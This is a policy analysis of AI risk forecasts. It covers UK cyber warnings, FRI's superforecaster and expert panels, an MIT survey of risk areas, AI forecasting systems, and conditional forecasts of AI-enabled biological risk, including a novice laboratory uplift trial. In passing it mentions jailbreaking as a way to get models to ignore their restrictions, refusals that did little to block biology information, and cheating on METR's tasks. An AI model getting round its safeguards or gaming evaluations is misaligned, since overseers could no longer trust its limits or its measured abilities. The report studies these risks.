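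In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting. It also asked companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and to join the free Early Warning service run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, published a letter in the Financial Times at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Six days later the communications regulator, Ofcom, told operators of essential services to assess the risks from new models and act in line with their existing security duties (Black, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, 2026).

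This was 11 months after NCSC's May 2025 assessment and seven months before its successor. Had the ministers waited for the next assessment, businesses would have lost those seven months, in which the task horizon nearly triples at a 4.7-month doubling time. The ministers also did not need to know the exact doubling time, because updating software and keeping backups is worthwhile whether it is four months or eight. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NCSC's Peter Haigh made the same point in December, when he acknowledged that only the urgency of his advice after AISI's newest test was new.

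The ministers were less careful with the numbers, writing that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. In February, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of cyber tasks in one set of tests. Using 4 months instead of 4.7 nearly doubles the growth over two years, from 34-fold to 64-fold, and moves the 40-hour task from just outside a 24-month forecast to inside it. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, but they did not say so. A business leader could also easily have read their sentence to mean that the threat doubles every 4 months, which AISI never claimed.

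The letter also did not revise any likelihood judgement. Kendall and Jarvis said the danger was growing faster, but gave no new probability for fully automated attacks or for critical systems becoming more vulnerable. A company deciding whether to replace an old control system over three years needed those probabilities more than the doubling time.

In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The task horizon would grow about 5-fold over the 18 months between NCSC's last two AI assessments if it doubled every 8 months, and about 14-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

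The April response depended on officials noticing that Mythos Preview was important and deciding to act. A warning indicator tied to the trend would be more dependable. For example, NCSC could commit to publishing revised likelihood bands within a month whenever two leading models from different companies exceed the top of AISI's fitted range. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would probably have triggered that review by May 2026.

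## Expert and superforecaster panels on AI

Task horizons cover only work that researchers can test. No benchmark measures the chance that AI will cause a disaster by 2031, or that a government will block a new model's release, so researchers ask panels for probabilities. Most panels combine specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The best-documented results on AI come from a tournament that closed in October 2022.

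### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then debated the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate, and everyone submitted individual forecasts again. FRI rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Their answers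 were therefore far more considered than the quick estimates in Friedman's survey of NATO officials.

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to four AI outcomes that occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

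| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The clearest miss was the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, nearly 33 months after the forecasts closed. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, a "remote chance" on the UK yardstick. If all four outcomes are treated as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' probabilities have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' have 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

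### Why four misses do not make a calibration curve

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But rapid improvement in language models probably drove all four. The chance of all four happening cannot exceed the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts, and it would be close to those limits if the outcomes nearly always happened together. Even at those upper limits, the superforecasters badly misjudged the pace of AI, while the experts made an error that a well-calibrated group would make occasionally.

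A calibration curve for a group's forecasts must count all the events that the group rated near 10%, including those that never happened. All four of these events happened. If the superforecasters had also given 10% to 36 other AI events, none of which occurred, then 4 in 40 would have come true and their 10% would have been exactly right.

The sample is also much too small. Testing whether events given a 10% chance really happen 10% of the time, rather than 25%, would take about 40 independent events forecast at 10%, and the test would still miss the difference about one time in five. The tournament has only 38 settled questions across all subjects and probability levels. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of a much larger record, about one million settled questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Stated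 probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress, though the size of the error is less well established. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, underestimated progress on two difficult benchmarks. Forecasters did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023. The evidence overlaps, since MATH and MMLU were among the benchmarks that surprised people both times. Experts did even worse than the forecasters in Steinhardt's case, so the 2022 tournament is not enough to show that AI experts are generally more accurate.

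### The opposite error on climate technology

By contrast, participants overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the median expert 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

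In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A planner therefore can't correct a panel's forecasts by assuming that forecasters always underestimate new technology. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers can raise a test score by releasing a better model, while cheap hydrogen needs new plants, cheap power and buyers. Many AI harms depend both on better models and on slower changes in how people and industries use technology. An AI model may become able to find flaws in industrial control systems within a year, but attackers still have to adopt it, and operators may take a decade to replace the equipment.

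### Medians and simple rules

Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the settled questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

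Individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. The no-change rule assumes that a quantity will stay at its latest value and that an event that has not happened will not happen. The trend rule assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. FRI attributes the rules' success to the choice of questions, many of which concerned improbable events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. On carbon capture, for example, a forecast of almost no growth would have beaten both medians.

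This is humbling for the participants, but the no-change rule is still not a good way to plan for AI, because it would have failed on all four AI outcomes. The rules are better used as a check on panel forecasts. If a panel's forecast differs from both, the planner should ask what the panellists know that justifies the difference.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Suppose five people give an event chances of 30%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and each forecast's penalty is its squared error. The median is 60%. If the event happens, the five people's average penalty is 0.19 and the median's is 0.16. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.43 and 0.36. The median has the lower penalty in both cases because it ignores the extreme forecasts, which can have large penalties. In the tournament, median forecasts showed weak signs of beating the no-change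 rule, but not the trend rule.

A median can't remove an error that most of the panel shares. If five forecasters put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold at 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, the median is 3%, which doesn't show that one of them correctly thought it was likely. Planners should therefore also ask for the spread of forecasts and read the reasons behind the 60% forecast.

FRI had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe, but so far participants' accuracy on the settled questions has had almost no correlation with their views of the risks to humanity by 2100. The next group of questions settles in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

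### LEAP and its settling rules

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys similar groups repeatedly over three years. The respondents are AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. The first wave of questions was in summer 2025. Repeated surveys let FRI see when people change their minds, which it could not do with a single tournament.

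*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median reported without its spread leaves out both. The experts mostly predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence.

An early FRI question shows how the rule for settling a question can change what people are forecasting. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out, FRI had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of panellists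 to call it rapid, would have given the same answer as someone who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance. Titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* proposes asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored. FRI corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. A panel vote is a reasonable way to settle a vague question, provided readers know that the result is a forecast of that vote.

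The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does not appear to have scored LEAP's forecasts yet. The earliest dates covered by the forecasts in its 2026 surveys fall at the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which FRI published in June, reports panellists' forecasts of METR's task horizon for the end of 2026. That question is still open in early December. Like Cotra's forecast, it will be awkward to settle because METR has since changed its tasks, and the answer may also depend on how METR treats cheating.

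There are early signs that LEAP's panellists are repeating the error of 2022. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the fourth wave, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, it noted that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd has some stake in this finding because he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, but he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow.

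### LEAP's forecasts of harm

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, shifted its focus from AI capabilities to harm. The table gives the main results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

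| Event | Date | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% (superforecasters 70%, public 35%) |
| AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Slow: 0.08%; 1%; 2%. Rapid: 1%; 5%; 10% |
| US, UK or EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 2028; 2030; 2034 | 25%; 50%; 75% |
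| Two of today's eight largest democracies become authoritarian | 2040 | Rapid: about 25% |
| Annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | 2026; 2028; 2031 | Slow: $25bn; $35bn; $46bn. Rapid: $31bn; $50bn; $70bn |

The 62% covers a 24-year period. If the event happens at all, both experts and superforecasters put the chance that it happens before 2031 at 25%, and before 2035 at 50%. Multiplying the experts' medians (0.62 × 0.25) gives a 15.5% chance of the event before 2031, which is "highly unlikely" on the UK yardstick. If that chance is spread evenly over time, it comes to about 6–7% in two years, for which the yardstick has no phrase. If the danger grows as AI improves, the figure for the next two years would be lower. These conversions are rough because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the panellists' individual products.

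On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The survey's question about restricting a release covered only initial release, so FRI correctly did not count the suspension, which affected models that were already out. But a company planning for sudden loss of access to a model would care little whether the restriction came before or after release, so the 25% forecast for 2028 understates its risk.

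The cybercrime forecasts can be compared with the simple rules from the 2022 tournament. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. If they keep rising by the same number of dollars each year, they will reach about $32 billion in 2028 and $42 billion in 2031, slightly below the experts' slow scenario. If they keep rising by the same percentage, they will reach about $43 billion and $87 billion. The experts forecast $70 billion for 2031 in their rapid scenario, which implies growth of about 22% a year. They therefore expect losses to grow more slowly in a world where AI overtakes the best humans than they did from 2022 to 2025. The experts may expect AI to help defenders too, but a planner should ask for that argument before relying on the figure.

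The conditions also delay scoring. The FBI's total for 2026 will be known long before anyone can say whether AI progress to 2030 was slow or rapid, and until then nobody will know which of the two 2026 forecasts applied. But if the total falls well outside $25–31 billion, both forecasts will look poor.

### The MIT expert survey

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported much more alarming numbers. The team surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries on 24 areas of AI risk, in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Experts rated only the areas they claimed to know, so each area had between 34 and 163 raters.

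For each area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Under business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risk, they gave catastrophic harm an average chance of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. The table shows the five areas with the highest expected severity. Its last column assumes that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

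| Risk area | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, defined "catastrophic" broadly enough to include more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, a total surveillance state or a global breakdown of trust. Experts had to use the highest level of severity reached under any of ten kinds of harm, so a purely financial loss could count as catastrophic.

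This accounts for much of the gap between the survey and LEAP's 0.08–1% probability of a catastrophe that kills over 800 million people by 2030. It does not explain the gap with LEAP's smaller harm event, which can come from any use of AI. That event requires only 50 deaths, a threshold 20,000 times lower than MIT's, or $100 billion in damage, the same as MIT's. LEAP's experts gave it about a 15% chance by 2031, while MIT's gave a 21% chance to catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030.

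Some of the remaining difference may come from intangible harms, which LEAP's event excludes, and some from adding up small losses. LEAP's question is about a single event, while the MIT question is about the level of harm that will "occur from" a risk over five years. Under the LEAP experts' slow scenario, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. An expert who attributed most of those losses to AI and added them together would conclude that a catastrophe was nearly certain, even without expecting any single large disaster.

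Another difference is that LEAP reports medians and the MIT survey reports means. If five experts put the probability of catastrophic harm at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is just over 20%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about catastrophic harm, so the mean estimates for it could be well above what a typical expert believed.

### What spreading 100 points does

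People who divide a total among several boxes tend to put something in every box, a habit that psychologists call partition dependence. With five levels of harm, someone with no opinion who spreads the points evenly gives catastrophe 20%. If experts are partly drawn towards an even spread, their answer is

r = (1 − w)b + 20w

Here r is the reported percentage, b is the percentage the expert would give if asked about catastrophe alone, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. If r is 10%, then b is 7.5% when w = 0.2, 3.3% when w = 0.4, and 0% when w = 0.5.

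The effect could therefore be large for areas just above 10%, and the headline count of 18 areas could shrink considerably. But an even spread cannot explain the highest figures. A reported 21.5% is already above 20%, so removing the pull toward 20% would raise it slightly, to 22.5% at w = 0.4. The experts also did not spread their points evenly in the leading areas, where severity averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale, compared with 3 for an even spread. Means and broad definitions better explain the highest figures.

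The scale also distorts answers because it has a gap between severe financial harm, which ends at $10 billion, and catastrophic harm, which begins at $100 billion. An expert who expects a $50 billion loss has to round it up or down. The researchers created the gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

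The researchers could measure the pull by asking half of a new panel directly about catastrophe and giving the other half the five levels. They could also merge "negligible" and "minor" into one level. If panelists then assigned catastrophe a higher probability, the number of levels would be affecting their answers. The value of w is unknown until someone runs such a test.

Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the definitions could move areas across the 10% line. They also acknowledge that their experts have no proven forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be unusually worried. The 2022 tournament partly supports the experts, since those with the higher figures were more accurate on AI. But those forecasts concerned test scores and a mathematics medal, and no comparable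 scored record exists for large-scale harm.

A planner also cannot combine the areas into one overall probability as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but these areas overlap heavily. AI-designed malware, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability. The survey is more useful for choosing which risks to examine first, though the top four are too close to rank. For decisions that depend on the probability itself, such as how much to spend on backup systems, LEAP's questions are a better starting point because they define the event and threshold more precisely.

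### Can AI forecasting systems replace the panels?

Recruiting a panel is expensive and slow, while an AI system can read the news and produce a probability within minutes. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that superforecasters still outperformed the leading models on ForecastBench, FRI's running test of forecasting accuracy. By July 2026, FRI considered several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compares new models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

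The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. On a scale where zero is a tie and negative scores mean the professionals won, the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two scores are close to a tie, and the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, but the four best individual forecasters that summer were all human. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so pooling forecasts does not help much if most of the forecasters are weak.

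AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. With hundreds of entrants, luck strongly affects who finishes first, so the Cup is weaker evidence than the repeated comparisons. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds such systems, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thinks they are close to human performance, though he did not think so a year earlier.

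For short-range questions about politics and economics, then, a government department could reasonably use an AI system where it would once have hired a small panel. Two-year forecasts of AI risk are harder. Many are conditional, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that FRI's tests about a year ago found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Researchers consulted for it in late 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Developers can't confidently test a system on old questions instead of waiting for new ones to resolve, because the system may have had access to the answers, a problem that *AI forecasting in 2026* stresses.

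AI systems have begun to make forecasts about AI that can be checked later. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked several models to predict scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the most optimistic forecast, that the best score without tools would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027. FRI could put LEAP's questions to such systems now, with the same rules for settling answers that it gives its human panellists, and score both in 2028.

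## Conditional forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

An official deciding whether to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA needs to know how likely a human-caused epidemic would be with the rule and without it. This requires a pair of conditional forecasts rather than a single overall probability. In July 2025, FRI and its collaborators published conditional forecasts on language models and biological risk. Some of the conditions were test results that researchers could check within months, unlike LEAP's scenarios for 2030.

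### What the experts forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. All participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then repeated the estimate under 13 assumptions about what language models could do.

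One assumption was that, in early 2026, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Another was that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. For this second assumption, participants also estimated how far safeguards would lower the risk.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
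|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4% in the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is the risk with safeguards under the influenza assumption, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Because it appears close to the 1.5% in the abstract, a reader could easily take it as the risk with safeguards once models pass the virology test. The safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points, not the 1.1 that this misreading implies.

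The forecast reduction in risk was for all the safeguards combined. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and protect them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. A government that adopted only the screening rule could not claim the whole reduction. The ban on downloadable models would be especially hard to achieve now, because NCSC was already describing open models as cheap and capable by November 2026.

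All four probabilities are a "remote chance" on the UK yardstick. Even if the 1.5% held for two years, the combined probability would be only about 3%, which is in the same band. A minister who saw only the phrase would not learn that experts thought the risk could rise fivefold.

### Three questions inside one probability

The overall risk is a sum over two possibilities, that the capability arrives in time or that it does not:

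R = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

Here R is the overall probability of the epidemic, q is the chance that the capability arrives by the stated date, r₁ is the risk if it does and r₀ is the risk if it does not. For the virology test, the experts' medians give R = 0.3% and r₁ = 1.5%. Those two figures already limit q. Since q × 1.5% cannot exceed the total of 0.3%, q can be at most 20%. If q was 10%, for example, r₀ must have been about 0.17%:

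0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × 0.17% = 0.30%

This calculation is approximate because it uses medians, but it shows that the 0.3% already includes some chance that the capability arrives, so it is not the risk in a world without advanced AI.

Separating the terms is useful because different people can estimate each one. AI evaluators can estimate q and keep testing until the capability appears. Biosecurity experts are better placed to estimate r₁, and regulators need to know how much of r₁ a policy would remove. Officials who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. They can then write a rule that takes effect once a model passes a specified test.

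The value of the policy then depends heavily on q. In the influenza case, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points if AI has reached the capability. With a 10% chance that it will, the expected reduction is 0.085 points, not counting any benefit the safeguards have if AI does not reach it. Since the event kills at least 100,000 people, the safeguards prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year in the first case and at least 85 in the second. Officials can compare these figures with the cost of the safeguards.

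However, a conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of the condition. A forecaster told in 2024 that a model would match expert virologists by early 2026 would also conclude that AI was progressing quickly in general, and would expect more powerful systems by 2028. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may come from that inference. If so, stopping models from answering virology questions would reduce the risk by less than 1.2 percentage points.

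### A capability that came years early

Most participants did not expect a model to match the top virologists until after 2030. Within months of the survey, FRI and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The typical forecast was at least five years too late, an error in the same direction as those in the 2022 tournament.

The discovery raises q to 100%, so R becomes r₁, or 1.5%. If the experts were right about r₁, their mistake about timing alone made the overall forecast too low by a factor of five. The other estimates did not depend on when the capability arrived, so an official could in principle have kept them and quickly updated the forecast by replacing q. If FRI had collected only the overall forecast of 0.3%, nobody could have told how much to revise it.

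This repair assumes that the surprise is not evidence about r₁, which is doubtful. A forecaster who expects AI to fail a test until the 2030s presumably thinks that passing it takes close to an expert's full competence. If a model passes years early, AI may have that competence, or the test may have been easier for a language model than it looked. In the second case, passing it is weaker evidence of danger, and r₁ should fall.

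FRI's next survey gives some support to the second explanation. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the responses of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They were surveyed sometime after August 2025, when o3's result had been public for months. Even so, the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. The definition was slightly broader this time, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so the figure should have been higher if anything.

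If these 77 people had shared the earlier panel's view of the virology test, their median would have been near 1.5%. They were different people, and some may not have heard about o3. The first panel's conditional answers may also have been too high because of how FRI asked for them. Asking people about one alarming capability at a time may raise their estimates partly by drawing their attention to it. Either way, an official who had automatically switched to 1.5% in April 2025 would have been using a figure that a new panel did not support.

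Individual forecasts differed by much more than the gap between the medians of 0.3% and 1.5%. In the second survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The medians are better evidence of which conditions worry experts than of the level of risk.

Epidemics are too rare to show quickly which estimate of the risk is right. Suppose one group thinks the annual risk is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower figure only slightly, by a factor of 0.997/0.985. The evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after nearly 250 such years. Researchers who want to check r₁ sooner have to test the steps between a high score and an epidemic.

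### Testing the step from score to skill

One way to estimate r₁ is to build it up from those steps. Luca Righetti, a co-author of FRI's 2025 study, did this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. According to the abstract, suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also had significant effects in a study of the other parts of an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly 2 million deaths per such epidemic.

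His estimate is in the same range as FRI's but does not independently support it, because FRI helped him survey forecasters. The advantage of his estimate is that other researchers can measure the 10-point condition by experiment.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. Their trial involved 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant worked without human help in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The tasks together modelled the process of making a virus, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

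The trial measured what the models could contribute without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. The models included o3, which matches expert virologists on a written test, so the trial was a fairly direct test of whether such a model makes novices competent in a laboratory.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A standard interval for the difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not meet Righetti's 10-point condition, even though these tasks were easier than making influenza virus from start to finish.

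The result surprised the forecasters in FRI's second survey, who had predicted it in advance.

| Group | Forecast with internet only | Forecast with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so this could be chance. Experts as a group greatly underestimated how soon models would master the written test, then greatly overestimated how much models would help novices. A forecast of harm depends on both estimates, and the first error makes it too low while the second makes it too high. Correcting only the timing error, as the switch from 0.3% to 1.5% does, could leave the forecast further from the truth.

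When FRI showed 65 of the forecasters the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable because the definition of the outbreak included laboratory accidents, and a trial of novices provides no evidence about those or about attackers with scientific training.

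### What the trial leaves open

The confidence interval is wide because so few people finished. If two more participants with AI had succeeded, the AI group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore a weak finding. It counts against the dramatic effects that many forecasters expected, but the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

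Partial progress points to a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less trust than the planned one because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished. But it uses much more of the data, and 1.42 is a better single estimate of the effect than 0.79, which depends on nine people.

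The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But a real group could take longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with training or use more specialised software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

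The models are also old. The newest one in the trial came out on 18 August 2025, four days before the trial ended, and was more than 15 months old by December 2026. How much newer models would help depends on why participants failed. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the hardest tasks, and later versions may well have fixed that. Newer models can do less about a lack of hands-on practice. Results were quite different for biology tasks done on a computer, which do not require that practice. Scale Labs, working with SecureBio and university researchers, found that novices with AI consistently beat novices with only the internet at these tasks, and beat trained experts on several tests.

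Scale Labs also found that models' refusals did little to keep people from the relevant information. The 0.4% forecast assumes that protections against jailbreaking are in force, so a company's statement that it has installed them does not justify using that figure unless tests show that they work.

Repeating the trial with current models would be the most direct way to update r₁, and FRI has asked forecasters what they would predict given different results. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 would be 0.7%. If half of those with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A government could use the 25% result as a warning indicator and decide now which safeguards it would introduce if a trial reached it.

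A repeat trial of the same size would be likely to detect a jump to 25%, but not the slower increase that forecasters expect. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted a 7% success rate with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. An increase from 6.6% to 11% is less than a doubling, so a trial with 77 people in each group would probably miss it. The results also took almost six months to publish after the last session, so each result describes models that companies may already have replaced.

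### The forecasts that developers owe the EU

AI developers can help governments estimate q because they know what they are training and when they plan to release it. In Europe, some have agreed to forecast what their models will be able to do. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported in July 2025 that the European Commission had released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to comply with the EU's AI Act.

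The forecasting duty is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. For each large-scale risk a model could create, a company defines tiers based on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then writes a safety framework, which under Measure 1.1 must include an estimate of when it reasonably expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its current models have reached.

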